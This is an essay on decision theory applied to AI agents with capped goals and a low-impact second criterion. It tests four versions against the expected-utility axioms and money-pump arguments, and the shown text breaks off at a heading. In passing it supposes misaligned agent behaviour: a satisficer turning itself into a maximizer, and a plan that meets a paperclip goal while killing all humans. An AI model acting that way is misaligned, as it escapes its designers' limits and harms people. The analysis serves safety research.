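# Capped goals with a second criterion: can an agent that does enough and then minimizes its impact be exploited?

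## What is a capped goal with a second criterion, and what would it mean to exploit it?

An artificial agent with a capped goal and a second criterion pursues its primary goal only up to a fixed level, the cap, and uses the second criterion to choose among plans that do equally well on that goal. In most proposals the second criterion is low impact, so of the plans that do enough, the agent takes the one that changes the rest of the world least. In the usual example from writing on AI safety, such an agent, asked for ten paperclips, should make ten and leave everything else much as it was.

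A maximizer, by contrast, always picks the option with the highest expected value of its goal, and an eleventh paperclip is always worth something to it. Some versions of the capped agent also differ from the agent of textbook decision theory, which ranks its options by a single number. Some decision theorists hold that agents that depart from the textbook model can be exploited. Whether this is true of a capped agent depends on what "enough" means when the agent can never be quite certain of success.

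### The hope behind the design

In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes the agent many people have in mind, one that makes the least effort its goal requires and disturbs the outside world no more than it has to. If it cannot reach the goal without making a mess, it accepts not reaching it. An agent that stops at good enough is commonly called a satisficer. Armstrong objects that a cap alone does not produce the agent people imagine, because it determines which plans are good enough but not which of those the agent takes. One commenter on the post gives an example in which "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" score about the same on the agent's own scale, so the agent may take whichever its search finds first.

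As a remedy, another commenter suggests sorting the candidate plans by effort and harmful side effects and having the agent take the first one that is good enough. This ordering is a second criterion. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains early in its list, blocking the sun with a satellite much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there.

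A capped goal is harder to specify when the agent can't be certain it has reached the cap. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent that wants ten paperclips and nothing else. Even when all ten seem finished, the agent serves its goal better by continuing to check them than by stopping. The cap limits the number of paperclips but not the effort spent making sure of them, so the designer also has to decide how much certainty is enough.

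We can define "disturbs little else" using an impact measure, a number meant to measure how much an agent's actions change the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews two well-known ones. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for cutting off desirable states that it could otherwise have reached, and attainable utility preservation penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. For now, we can assume that some such measure exists and that lower is better.

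Recent papers propose designs that rank their criteria in this way. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that an instruction to shut down should take strict priority over whatever task the system is helping with. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that current AI systems first filter out every action that violates an active constraint, such as privacy or legality, and then optimize softer preferences, such as helpfulness and style, among the remaining actions. Some designs reverse the order discussed here. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, ranks a low-impact layer above the task. An agent that put minimizing its impact on the whole world ahead of its task would seldom have a reason to start work, so such a design has to restrict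 what the impact layer covers. The capped design puts the task first and relies on the cap to keep the task from overriding every other consideration.

### Lotteries, expected utility and the four axioms

Decision theorists treat an uncertain plan as a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A lottery's expected utility is found by giving each outcome a number, multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show where the numbers can come from. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75. This number measures how much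 risk of Amsterdam the traveller would accept for a chance of Cardiff.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this scheme if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Below, X, Y and Z are lotteries, and a mixture of X and Z is a lottery that yields X with some probability and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still cannot when the egg comes with an extra dollar, breaks this axiom.
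- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Whoever prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam should prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Whoever prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.
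- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse. The traveller who would accept a small enough risk of Amsterdam for a chance of Cardiff, and would refuse a large one, satisfies it.

People often violate independence, and the standard example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so by independence the preference should not change.

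Continuity matters most for capped agents. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example of violating it. A person prefers two candy bars to one, and either of these to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for a chance of two candy bars instead of one. Continuity requires that some mixture of two candy bars and death be better than one candy bar, but for this person none is. Many readers will find this person sensible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny risk of death for a modest reward.

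An agent with a lexicographic preference breaks continuity in the same way. It ranks options by one criterion and considers the next only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with a small planning problem in which an agent chooses between routes that differ in safety and reward. The agent takes the safer route even if it must give up a high reward, and it considers reward only when routes are equally safe. The paper also mentions a common practical case close to the capped design, in which the first priority is to achieve some goal and the second is to minimize the time it takes. If an agent puts paperclips first and impact second, it treats failure as the person with the candy bars treated sudden death, and won't accept even a slightly larger chance of it for any reduction in impact.

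### Three charges that people run together

"Exploitable", "self-defeating" and "incoherent" are three separate criticisms, and one can apply to an agent when another doesn't. Critics of agents that break the axioms tend to use the words interchangeably.

The charge of exploitability is that someone could run a money pump on the agent, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off than if it had refused them all. Gustafsson opens with an example from the 1950s. An academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000 but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the salary is much higher. The academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each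 switch, so after three switches the academic is back at the full professorship and $60 poorer. Because the academic's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the dean can start again.

This example proves little as it stands, because an academic who knew what was coming could refuse. Gustafsson requires that the victim know every offer in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that anything is wrong with your preferences. An academic with foresight would see that the second switch leads to the third, and so to paying to end up back at the start, and would stop at the assistant professorship.

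Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to leave the academic with the full professorship and end the matter. If the academic declines, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the academic declines that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post over the full one. To avoid that outcome, they would accept the associate post when it was offered. Refusing to pay would lead to the associate post, and the academic prefers the full professorship to that, even after a small payment. So the academic pays at once for something that was free. This pump depends on the same foresight that blocked the simple one. For continuity, Gustafsson claims only an argument that is almost a money pump.

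The second charge is that the agent chooses dominated options. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of success and an impact of 3 is dominated if the agent could have had the same chance with an impact of 1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), observes that writers on AI safety use "dominated", "exploited", "money-pumped" and several other phrases for roughly the same failing, and that exploitation is the case in which the agent's loss is someone else's gain. The academic who pays the dean ends up with a dominated result, the same job with less money, and so does an agent that wastes effort alone, though nobody gains from the wasted effort.

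The last charge is about representation. A real-valued function v represents an agent's preferences if v(X) is at least as large as v(Y) exactly when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. For a finite list of options, such a function exists whenever the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, because one can number the options from the bottom up. But if the list includes every lottery over the outcomes and v has to be an expected utility, then all four axioms have to hold, and an agent that violates any of them is unrepresentable in this sense.

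An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility won't necessarily lose anything as a result. Thornley argues this against a claim that had circulated in AI safety for about fifteen years, that "coherence theorems" show any such agent is liable to choose dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Showing that an unrepresentable agent will lose out requires a further argument, such as a money pump, and those arguments rest on their own assumptions about how the agent plans and chooses. Some capped agents could therefore turn out to be unrepresentable without being liable to lose out.

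### Four ways to define "enough"

Let u be the quantity the agent is meant to achieve, here the number of paperclips, and c the cap, here ten. Then min(u, c) is the smaller of the two, so twelve paperclips count as ten and seven count as seven. E[ ] stands for expected value and P( ) for probability. Each version below combines a test on the primary goal with the same second criterion, low expected impact.

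The exact version ranks plans lexicographically, first by E[min(u, c)] and then, only if two plans tie exactly, by impact.

The threshold version requires a minimum probability of success, say 90 per cent. Any plan with P(u ≥ c) ≥ 0.9 passes, and the agent takes the passing plan with the least expected impact. A requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability is called a chance constraint. The designer also has to specify what the agent does when no plan passes. In Armstrong's picture, it would give up the goal.

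In the tolerance version, the agent finds the plan with the highest E[min(u, c)], treats every plan within a set distance of it as tied, and chooses the least disruptive of these. The idea has a precedent in planning algorithms. Shakerinava and colleagues cite 2015 work by Wray and others in which each objective in a ranked list has some acceptable "slack". Applying the tolerance to two plans at a time, without reference to the best one available, would be a different rule.

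The expected-value version leaves u uncapped and is content once E[u] reaches a target. Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), uses an agent of this kind, which values paperclips one for one and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. (The post's main argument is that such an agent has an easy way to meet its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer.)

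The expected-value version is easy to confuse with the exact one, but an example from a commenter on Armstrong's post shows how much they differ. In the example, a plan has a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected number of paperclips is 10, so the plan meets a target of 9, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. If the agent instead caps the number of paperclips before taking the expectation, the 10^101 paperclips count for no more than the cap, so the plan is worth practically zero and the agent rejects it.

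### Three plans and their verdicts

Suppose an agent can choose among three plans for making ten paperclips, and that each plan either produces exactly ten or produces none. Write each plan as a pair, with the probability of success first and the expected impact second:

- A = (0.90, 1)
- B = (0.94, 5)
- C = (0.98, 9)

Plan A might use the wire already on the workbench. Plan B orders a spare roll, and Plan C adds a second machine and an inspector. None of the three dominates another, because each more reliable plan also has a larger impact.

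Each plan here yields either ten paperclips or none, so E[min(u, c)] is ten times the probability of success: 9.0 for A, 9.4 for B and 9.8 for C. Comparing the probabilities directly is simpler, and the tolerance below is expressed in terms of probability.

| Version | Test on the primary goal | Plans that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | highest E[min(u, c)] | C | C |
| Threshold | P(u ≥ c) ≥ 0.90 | A, B, C | A |
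| Tolerance | within 0.05 of the best plan's probability of success | B, C | B |
| Expected-value | E[u] ≥ 9 | A, B, C | A |

The exact version selects C because C has the highest probability, 0.98. Impact would matter only if another plan also had a probability of exactly 0.98. With a 90 per cent threshold, all three plans pass, though A only just does, and the agent selects A because it has the least impact. With a tolerance of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, which excludes A, and the agent selects B because it has less impact than C. The expected-value version selects the same plan as the threshold version here, but only because none of the three plans is a long shot.

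Some of these results depend on the settings. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.92, the agent switches to B, and at 0.95 it switches to C. A tolerance of 0.10 would make A eligible again, while one of 0.03 would leave only C. The exact version has no such setting, so the designer doesn't have to choose an arbitrary number, but the agent must accept nine times A's impact for eight percentage points of reliability, whether or not the gain is worth it.

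Suppose a trader wants to make money from the agent by offering swaps it will accept. The agent holds plan C, and plans A and B are still available. In the exact version, the agent refuses to switch to either, however much that would reduce its impact. In the threshold version, it switches to A. In the tolerance version, it switches to B but won't then switch to A. Because the versions accept different swaps, whether the agent can be exploited will also depend on the version.

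## Which axioms does each version break, and can a utility function represent it?

A cap without a second criterion breaks none of the four axioms. An agent that maximizes E[min(u, c)] is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is flat from ten paperclips upward. Subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of impact breaks no axiom either, because every outcome still gets one number and the agent still maximizes its expected value. The agent breaks an axiom only when it gives success priority over impact, and which axiom it breaks depends on the form of the priority.

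### The exact version breaks only continuity

Every lottery has an E[min(u, c)] and an expected impact, so the exact version can compare any two lotteries. Its ranking is transitive because it orders lotteries by the first number and breaks ties with the second.

The exact version also satisfies independence. Suppose plan C succeeds with probability 0.98 at an impact of 9, and plan B with probability 0.94 at an impact of 5. The exact version prefers C. If each plan is replaced with a coin toss between that plan and certain failure with no impact, every score halves, to (0.49, 4.5) for C and (0.47, 2.5) for B. C still leads, by 0.02 instead of 0.04. If two plans tie on success, they still tie after the mixing, and the plan with the lower impact still has the lower impact, by a smaller margin. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the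 Existence of Optimal Policies*, show that this holds for any two criteria in strict order, provided that each is an expected value. The guarantee would not apply if a designer scored plans by their worst possible impact instead of their average.

Continuity is where the exact version fails. Consider three lotteries, written like the plans as a probability of success and an expected impact:

- X = (1, 1), certain success with low impact
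- Y = (1, 5), certain success with higher impact
- Z = (0, 0), certain failure with no impact

The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so continuity requires that it prefer some mixture of X and Z, with a nonzero chance of each, to Y. If the mixture yields X with probability α, its probability of success and its expected impact are both α. At α = 0.999999, choosing the mixture over Y would cut the agent's expected impact by four-fifths in exchange for a one-in-a-million risk of failure. The agent still prefers Y because Y is certain to succeed. The same holds for every α below 1, so the agent violates continuity.

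Some sets of three lotteries satisfy continuity. For example, a mixture of 97 per cent C and 3 per cent certain failure succeeds with probability 0.95 and is better than B, while an even mixture of the two is worse than B. The axiom fails when one of the two steps from the best lottery to the worst reduces success and the other only increases impact.

### Hausner's theorem and vector utilities

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern had touched on lexicographic utility in the 1947 edition of their book, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) notes, but only briefly.) In the form that Shakerinava and colleagues use, Hausner's theorem has two parts:

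- An agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and independent if and only if one can assign each outcome a vector, a list of d real numbers, so that the agent always prefers the lottery whose expected vector is lexicographically greater.
- When d = 1, continuity holds as well, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. When d is greater than 1, continuity fails.

The exact version assigns each outcome the vector (min(u, c), −impact). The expected vectors are (9.0, −1) for plan A, (9.4, −5) for plan B and (9.8, −9) for plan C, and C wins because its first entry is the highest. The agent still maximizes expected utility, but its utilities are pairs of numbers.

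*Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) compares such a ranking to a team of executives. The top executive chooses between two alternatives unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the choice to her second in command. Each entry of the vector is one executive's utility function. In the exact version, the executive in charge of impact receives only the choices about which the paperclip executive is indifferent.

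The number of entries in the vector depends on how many kinds of preference gap the agent has. Two gaps are of the same kind if a large enough chance of closing either one can outweigh a small chance of closing the other, and of different kinds if even the slightest chance of closing one outweighs near-certainty of closing the other. The exact version has two kinds, gaps in success and gaps in impact, so it needs two entries. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) extends the theorem to very general sets of lotteries, where there may be infinitely many kinds of gap and the vector may need infinitely many entries.

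Hausner's vectors are not unique. Adding any multiple of the first entry to the second changes no choices, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, and then both lotteries' second entries change by the same amount. But adding even a tiny multiple of the second entry to the first would change some choices, because a large enough reduction in impact could then outweigh a lower chance of success.

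### Why no real-valued function represents the exact version

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order on the plane. For such an order, the vector's two entries can't be combined into a single real number, even by putting success in the leading digits and impact in the trailing ones.

Suppose a real-valued function v represented the exact version's ranking. For each probability of success p between 0 and 1, there is a clean plan (p, 1) and a messy plan (p, 5). The clean plan is better, so v(p, 1) is greater than v(p, 5), and an open interval lies between the two values. At any higher probability q, the agent prefers even the messy plan to the clean plan at p, so the whole interval for q lies above the whole interval for p. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.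 Each interval contains a rational number, so each of these real numbers could be matched with a different rational. But v cannot exist, because the rationals are countable, meaning they can be listed in a sequence, and the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not.

Knoblauch uses the same two-row arrangement of points and appeals to Debreu's general criterion. Under this criterion, a real-valued function can represent a ranking only if there is a countable set of alternatives that includes, for any two alternatives that differ in rank, at least one ranked between them or tied with one of them.

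The argument requires a continuum of success probabilities. Software that stores probabilities and impacts in a fixed number of digits can distinguish only finitely many plans, and a real-valued function can represent the preference over those plans by giving success a large enough finite weight. Debreu's result therefore applies to the preference over all possible lotteries. It doesn't determine whether a computer can follow the rule, which only requires comparing two plans' success probabilities and, if those are equal, their impacts.

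The result also doesn't rule out a utility function with values in the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinite ones. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) uses a single function of this kind to represent preferences like these. Roughly, the agent's utility is an infinite number times its success, minus its impact, and the agent maximizes expected utility in the usual way. Herzberg's key assumption is that the slightest chance of a top outcome is better than any lottery over the lower ones, and he gives Pascal's wager as the historical example. The exact version assigns infinite utility to the tenth paperclip, so doubts about infinite utilities in Pascal's argument probably apply here too.

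### The threshold version has the opposite profile

It would be easy to conclude from Debreu's result that no real-valued function can represent a goal with a second criterion. This is wrong for the threshold version, at least if the designer settles how the agent ranks plans that fall short. Suppose it ranks those by their probability of success alone. Then for a plan with probability p and expected impact i, the following function represents the whole ranking:

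- V(p, i) = p, if p is below 0.9
- V(p, i) = 1 + 1/(1 + i), if p is 0.9 or more

The second line gives 1 plus a quantity between 0 and 1 that rises as impact falls. Plan A scores 1.5, plan B about 1.17 and plan C 1.1, which is the right order. A plan that falls short always scores below 1. For example, one with an 89 per cent chance of success and no impact scores 0.89. Any passing plan therefore ranks higher, however disruptive it is, because its score is above 1.

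Debreu's argument doesn't apply because the agent ignores impact below the threshold and ignores further gains in probability above it. In terms of Knoblauch's team, the top executive of the threshold version mostly checks whether a plan passes, and a pass-or-fail distinction needs only one gap in the number line instead of uncountably many. If the designer had the agent rank failing plans by probability and then break ties by impact, there would again be a clean plan and a messy one at every probability below 0.9, and no utility function could represent the ranking. If the agent instead ignores differences in probability among failing plans and takes the least disruptive one, as in Armstrong's picture of giving up, its ranking can be represented by 1/(1 + i) for failing plans and 1 + 1/(1 + i) for passing ones.

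However, V is not the expected value of any utility function over outcomes, because the threshold version violates independence. The agent prefers A to C, since both meet the threshold and A has less impact. A coin toss between A and certain failure with no impact gives (0.45, 0.5), and the same coin toss with C in place of A gives (0.49, 4.5). Both fall below the threshold, so the agent compares them by probability of success and prefers the one with C. No assignment of utilities to outcomes can produce this reversal, because mixing two lotteries equally with the same third lottery preserves the order of their expected utilities.

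Mixing both options with a good outcome can also reverse a preference. A plan with an 85 per cent chance of success and an impact of 1 falls short of the threshold, so the agent prefers C. Suppose each option is instead given a half chance of being replaced by certain success with an impact of 1. The first plan then has a 92.5 per cent chance of success and an expected impact of 1, while C has a 99 per cent chance and an expected impact of 5. Both now meet the threshold, so the agent prefers the first for its lower impact. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this second kind of reversal in a small environment with two actions, where the agent maximizes one expected reward on condition that another doesn't fall below zero. A trader would try to exploit such reversals.

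The threshold version also violates continuity, but at the threshold itself rather than where the exact version does. It satisfies continuity on the lotteries X, Y and Z above, since a mixture with 95 per cent of X is better than Y and one with 80 per cent is worse. Unlike the exact version, it therefore tolerates a small risk. But Plan A is exactly at the 90 per cent threshold, so mixing in any chance of failure, however small, drops it below the threshold and makes it worse than C. The agent prefers A to C, and C to failure, but no mixture of A and failure is better than C.

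When the threshold is 100 per cent, the agent tolerates no risk of some unacceptable event. Colaço Carr and colleagues give a real-valued function for this case. Plans without the risk get their ordinary expected utility, and every other plan gets a lower score that depends only on the size of the risk. This version satisfies half of independence, because mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can never reverse it. At 90 per cent even this half fails, as plans A and C showed.

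The expected-value version has the same structure as the threshold version, with E[u] in place of the probability of success, and the same coin toss between each plan and failure reverses the agent's preference between A and C. The tolerance version violates transitivity, a more basic axiom, if the agent applies it to two plans at a time. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent prefers A to B and B to C, because the probabilities in each pair are close enough to count as tied, but it prefers C to A. No utility function can represent this cycle, because A would need a higher value than itself.

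| Version | Complete | Transitive | Independent | Continuous | Real-valued function over all lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only, no second criterion | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, an expected utility |
| Exact | yes | yes | yes | no | no, but an expected vector |
| Threshold, with failing plans ranked by probability | yes | yes | no | no | yes, but not an expected utility |
| Expected-value, with failing plans ranked by E[u] | yes | yes | no | no | yes, but not an expected utility |
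| Tolerance, applied to pairs | yes | no | no | no | no |

Having a real-valued function is therefore a poor test of how far an agent departs from expected utility theory. The threshold version has such a function but breaks two axioms, while the exact version breaks only one and has no such function. The axioms also differ in standing. McCarthy and colleagues observe that writers often treat continuity as a technical condition adopted for mathematical convenience, and they take its weak support as a reason to regard independence as the essence of the theory. By that standard, the threshold version departs further because it violates independence, which the exact version satisfies. Someone who thinks every priority should give way to a large enough gain elsewhere will weigh the two versions differently.

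### What ties reveal about continuity

*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch, 2024) gives another way to distinguish these agents, by how often they are indifferent. With n possible outcomes, the lotteries form a space of n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. Lotteries that an expected-utility maximizer ranks equally fill flat slices of that space with one dimension fewer. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle and the ties lie along parallel lines. Conversely, Bauch proves that if an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and it has enough tied lotteries to span one such slice, then its preferences are continuous.

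With three outcomes, two different lotteries between which the agent is indifferent are enough. The exact version has no such pair when the outcomes are X, Y and Z. Tied lotteries must have the same probability of success and the same expected impact, and with only three outcomes those two numbers fix all the probabilities. Larger sets of outcomes do allow ties, but the set of tied lotteries always has one dimension too few for an expected-utility maximizer, because a tie must meet two conditions instead of one.

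This limits how far a designer can soften the exact version by keeping the strict priority and declaring a few nearly equal plans tied. With three outcomes, if even one pair of different lotteries is tied, either the whole ranking becomes continuous, and the agent trades success against impact at a fixed rate, or the ranking violates one of the other axioms. In Bauch's counterexample, which shows the second possibility, the agent ranks lotteries lexicographically, except that it treats all those with a probability of exactly one half on the best outcome as tied. Its ranking has all the ties the theorem requires but is still discontinuous, because the exception violates independence.

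### Plans that unfold over many steps

An agent that makes paperclips acts, sees what happens and acts again, rather than choosing a single lottery and waiting for the outcome. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never chooses at random.

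An earlier paper, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, added one axiom to the usual four. Memorylessness requires that past events not affect how the agent ranks the possible futures. Write e·τ for an event e followed by a sequence of events τ. The five axioms together imply that

u(e·τ) = r(e) + m(e) × u(τ)

where r(e) is a reward for the event and m(e) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The reason is short. Memorylessness makes the ranking of futures the same before and after e, and two expected-utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues repeat the argument without continuity. The reward becomes one of Hausner's vectors, and the multiplier becomes a matrix that can carry the first entry into the second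 but never the second into the first.

Two entries are enough under their condition Safety First, which assumes one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery over the other outcomes. Continuity still holds among those other outcomes. The bad outcome gets the utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility). For a lottery, the first entry is minus the probability of the bad outcome, and the second is the sum of the other outcomes' ordinary utilities, each weighted by its probability.

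Over a sequence of events, an event that neither ends the run nor causes the disaster has the utility

u(e·τ) = ( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ) )

where u₁ and u₂ are the two entries and γ(e) is a positive multiplier. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. It is there because a disaster is worth (−1, 0) whatever came before it, so a reward earned now has to vanish in the runs that end badly. Suppose a step has an impact of 2, so that r(e) = −2, and the rest of the run is safe with probability 0.9 and has a second entry of −3. With γ(e) = 1, the first entry is −0.1 and the second is 0.9 × (−2) − 3 = −4.8.

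A designer can apply this to a capped agent by treating failure to reach the cap as the disaster. A running count of paperclips violates memorylessness, because an agent with none prefers ten more to nine more, while an agent that already has one is content with nine. The designer can fix this by keeping the count in the state and having a final event record success or failure. A more awkward problem is that the formula gives every failure the utility (−1, 0), so the agent doesn't care how much disruption a failed attempt causes and has no reason to clean up once failure is certain. The exact version as defined here counts impact even in failed runs, which contradicts Safety First but fits the general vector theorem.

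For lexicographic decision processes with finitely many states and actions, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. The proof works through the entries in order, first solving the problem for success alone. The best policies for success are exactly those that choose only from the best actions in each state, so all other actions can be deleted. In the smaller problem, every policy does equally well on success, so minimizing impact is an ordinary problem with a single reward.

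Constrained decision processes lack this property. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that such a process has several reward functions, one of which the agent maximizes while the others restrict the policies it may use. The threshold version fits this description because it minimizes impact subject to a 90 per cent chance of success. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained processes violate and lexicographic ones satisfy.

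Suppose the agent finds good wire with probability 0.8 and then succeeds for certain with an impact of 1. Otherwise it has bad wire and must choose between a careless method, with a 0.5 chance of success and an impact of 1, and a careful method, which succeeds for certain with an impact of 9. At the start, planning to use the careless method on bad wire gives an overall chance of success of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which just meets the threshold, and does so with the least impact. But once the agent has bad wire, the careless method's 0.5 chance falls below the threshold and the same rule selects the careful method, so no policy is best both at the start and after the agent finds bad wire.

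If the chance of bad wire rises to 0.3, the careless method gives 0.85 overall and falls short. The agent can bring the overall chance back to 0.9 by tossing a weighted coin and being careless two times in three. Compared with always being careful, this cuts the expected impact from 3.4 to 1.8. So the agent's best behaviour with bad wire depends on how likely bad wire was beforehand, and may require a coin toss. An agent using the exact version takes the careful method in all these cases.

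The theorem for lexicographic processes requires the multipliers on each entry's own future value to be below 1, as discount factors usually are, but the safety-first formula fixes the multiplier on the first entry at exactly 1. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the safety-first agent in runs that could go on forever. A different result covers tasks of a fixed maximum length. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that on such tasks a deterministic policy, which may depend on the whole history, is optimal at every point whenever preferences are complete, transitive and never reversed by mixing. The proof doesn't use continuity. The exact version and the zero-risk rule above meet these conditions, but a requirement of 90 per cent does not.

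## Can an agent that breaks only continuity be money-pumped?

The exact version of the capped agent violates only continuity. Because it satisfies the other three axioms, no trader can lead it into a sure loss, so it can't be money-pumped in the strict sense. But it will pay a fixed fee to remove any risk of failure, however small, so a trader can collect the fee and almost never have to deliver anything in return. Gustafsson bases his argument for continuity on such trades. Whether the argument works depends on whether an agent may reasonably treat failure as infinitely worse than any amount of impact.

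### The violations that remain

For an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires some mixtures of X and Z to be better than Y and others worse. Gustafsson lists four ways to violate it:

- Every mixture is better than Y.
- Every mixture is worse than Y.
- Some mixture is exactly as good as Y, but no mixture is better than Y, or none is worse.
- The agent can't compare some mixture with Y, and again no mixture is better than Y, or none is worse.

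Completeness rules out the last of these, since a complete ranking has no gaps. Independence and transitivity together rule out a tie. Suppose a mixture with a 95 per cent chance of X ties with Y. By independence, raising the chance of X to 96 per cent makes the mixture better, and lowering it to 94 per cent makes it worse. By transitivity, the 96 per cent mixture is better than Y and the 94 per cent mixture is worse, which is all that continuity requires. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms can therefore violate continuity only by ranking every mixture above Y or every mixture below it.

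The exact version breaks continuity in both ways, depending on the lotteries. It ranks every mixture of a clean success and a failure below a messy success, as the earlier example showed. But if X is a success, Y a clean failure and Z a messy failure, it ranks every mixture of X and Z above Y, because every mixture has some chance of success and Y has none. Gustafsson gives a money pump for each case, the Lexi-Pessimist Pump for the first and the Lexi-Optimist Pump for the second.

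### The two pumps

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump can use the lotteries that showed the exact version's discontinuity. Written as (chance of success, expected impact), they are X = (1, 1), Y = (1, 5) and Z = (0, 0). Suppose the agent's current plan yields X with probability 0.999999 and Z otherwise. A trader offers to supply the ten paperclips if the plan fails. In exchange, the agent must do the trader a favour that adds 3 to its impact whether or not the plan fails.

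The agent has (1, 4) with the guarantee and about (0.999999, 1) without it. It accepts the guarantee because 1 is more than 0.999999 and impact counts only in a tie. It would accept on the same terms if the risk of failure were one in a billion or one in a trillion. The trader gets the favour every time and, at the original risk, has to make paperclips on average once in a million deals.

Gustafsson derives the trade without assuming any particular goal. The agent prefers X to Y, so some fee is small enough that X minus the fee is still better than Y. Every mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, X minus the fee is better than every mixture, so an agent that holds a mixture will pay that fee for X, even if the mixture is almost certain to yield X.

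He separately assumes that such a fee exists, and calls this premise Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Despite the name, it is not the continuity axiom, because it concerns small payments, not small probabilities. He includes it so that an agent can't escape every money pump by refusing to pay for anything. The exact version satisfies the premise because X and Y differ by 4 units of impact, which leaves room for a fee of 3.

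The fee also has to be something the agent minds losing. Gustafsson points out that an agent with no preference for more money does nothing irrational by giving money away. A capped agent wouldn't mind handing over its eleventh paperclip, so a trader who wants to exploit it has to make it accept more impact instead.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump instead starts with an agent that is certain to fail, with no impact, because it has no wire and no way to get any. The trader offers it a one-in-a-million chance of ten paperclips in exchange for 5 units of impact. The agent prefers the resulting (0.000001, 5) to its current (0, 0). Armstrong's imagined satisficer, which accepts failure when success would require making a mess, would refuse the trade.

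Both pumps consist of a single offer, so the usual defences against money pumps don't help. An agent facing a series of offers may look ahead to see where the trades are leading, or adopt a plan at the start and stick to it, but neither defence applies to a single offer. Backward reasoning isn't among the premises of Gustafsson's argument for continuity. However, that argument assumes the other axioms, and his arguments for those do rely on backward reasoning.

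### Why it is only almost a money pump

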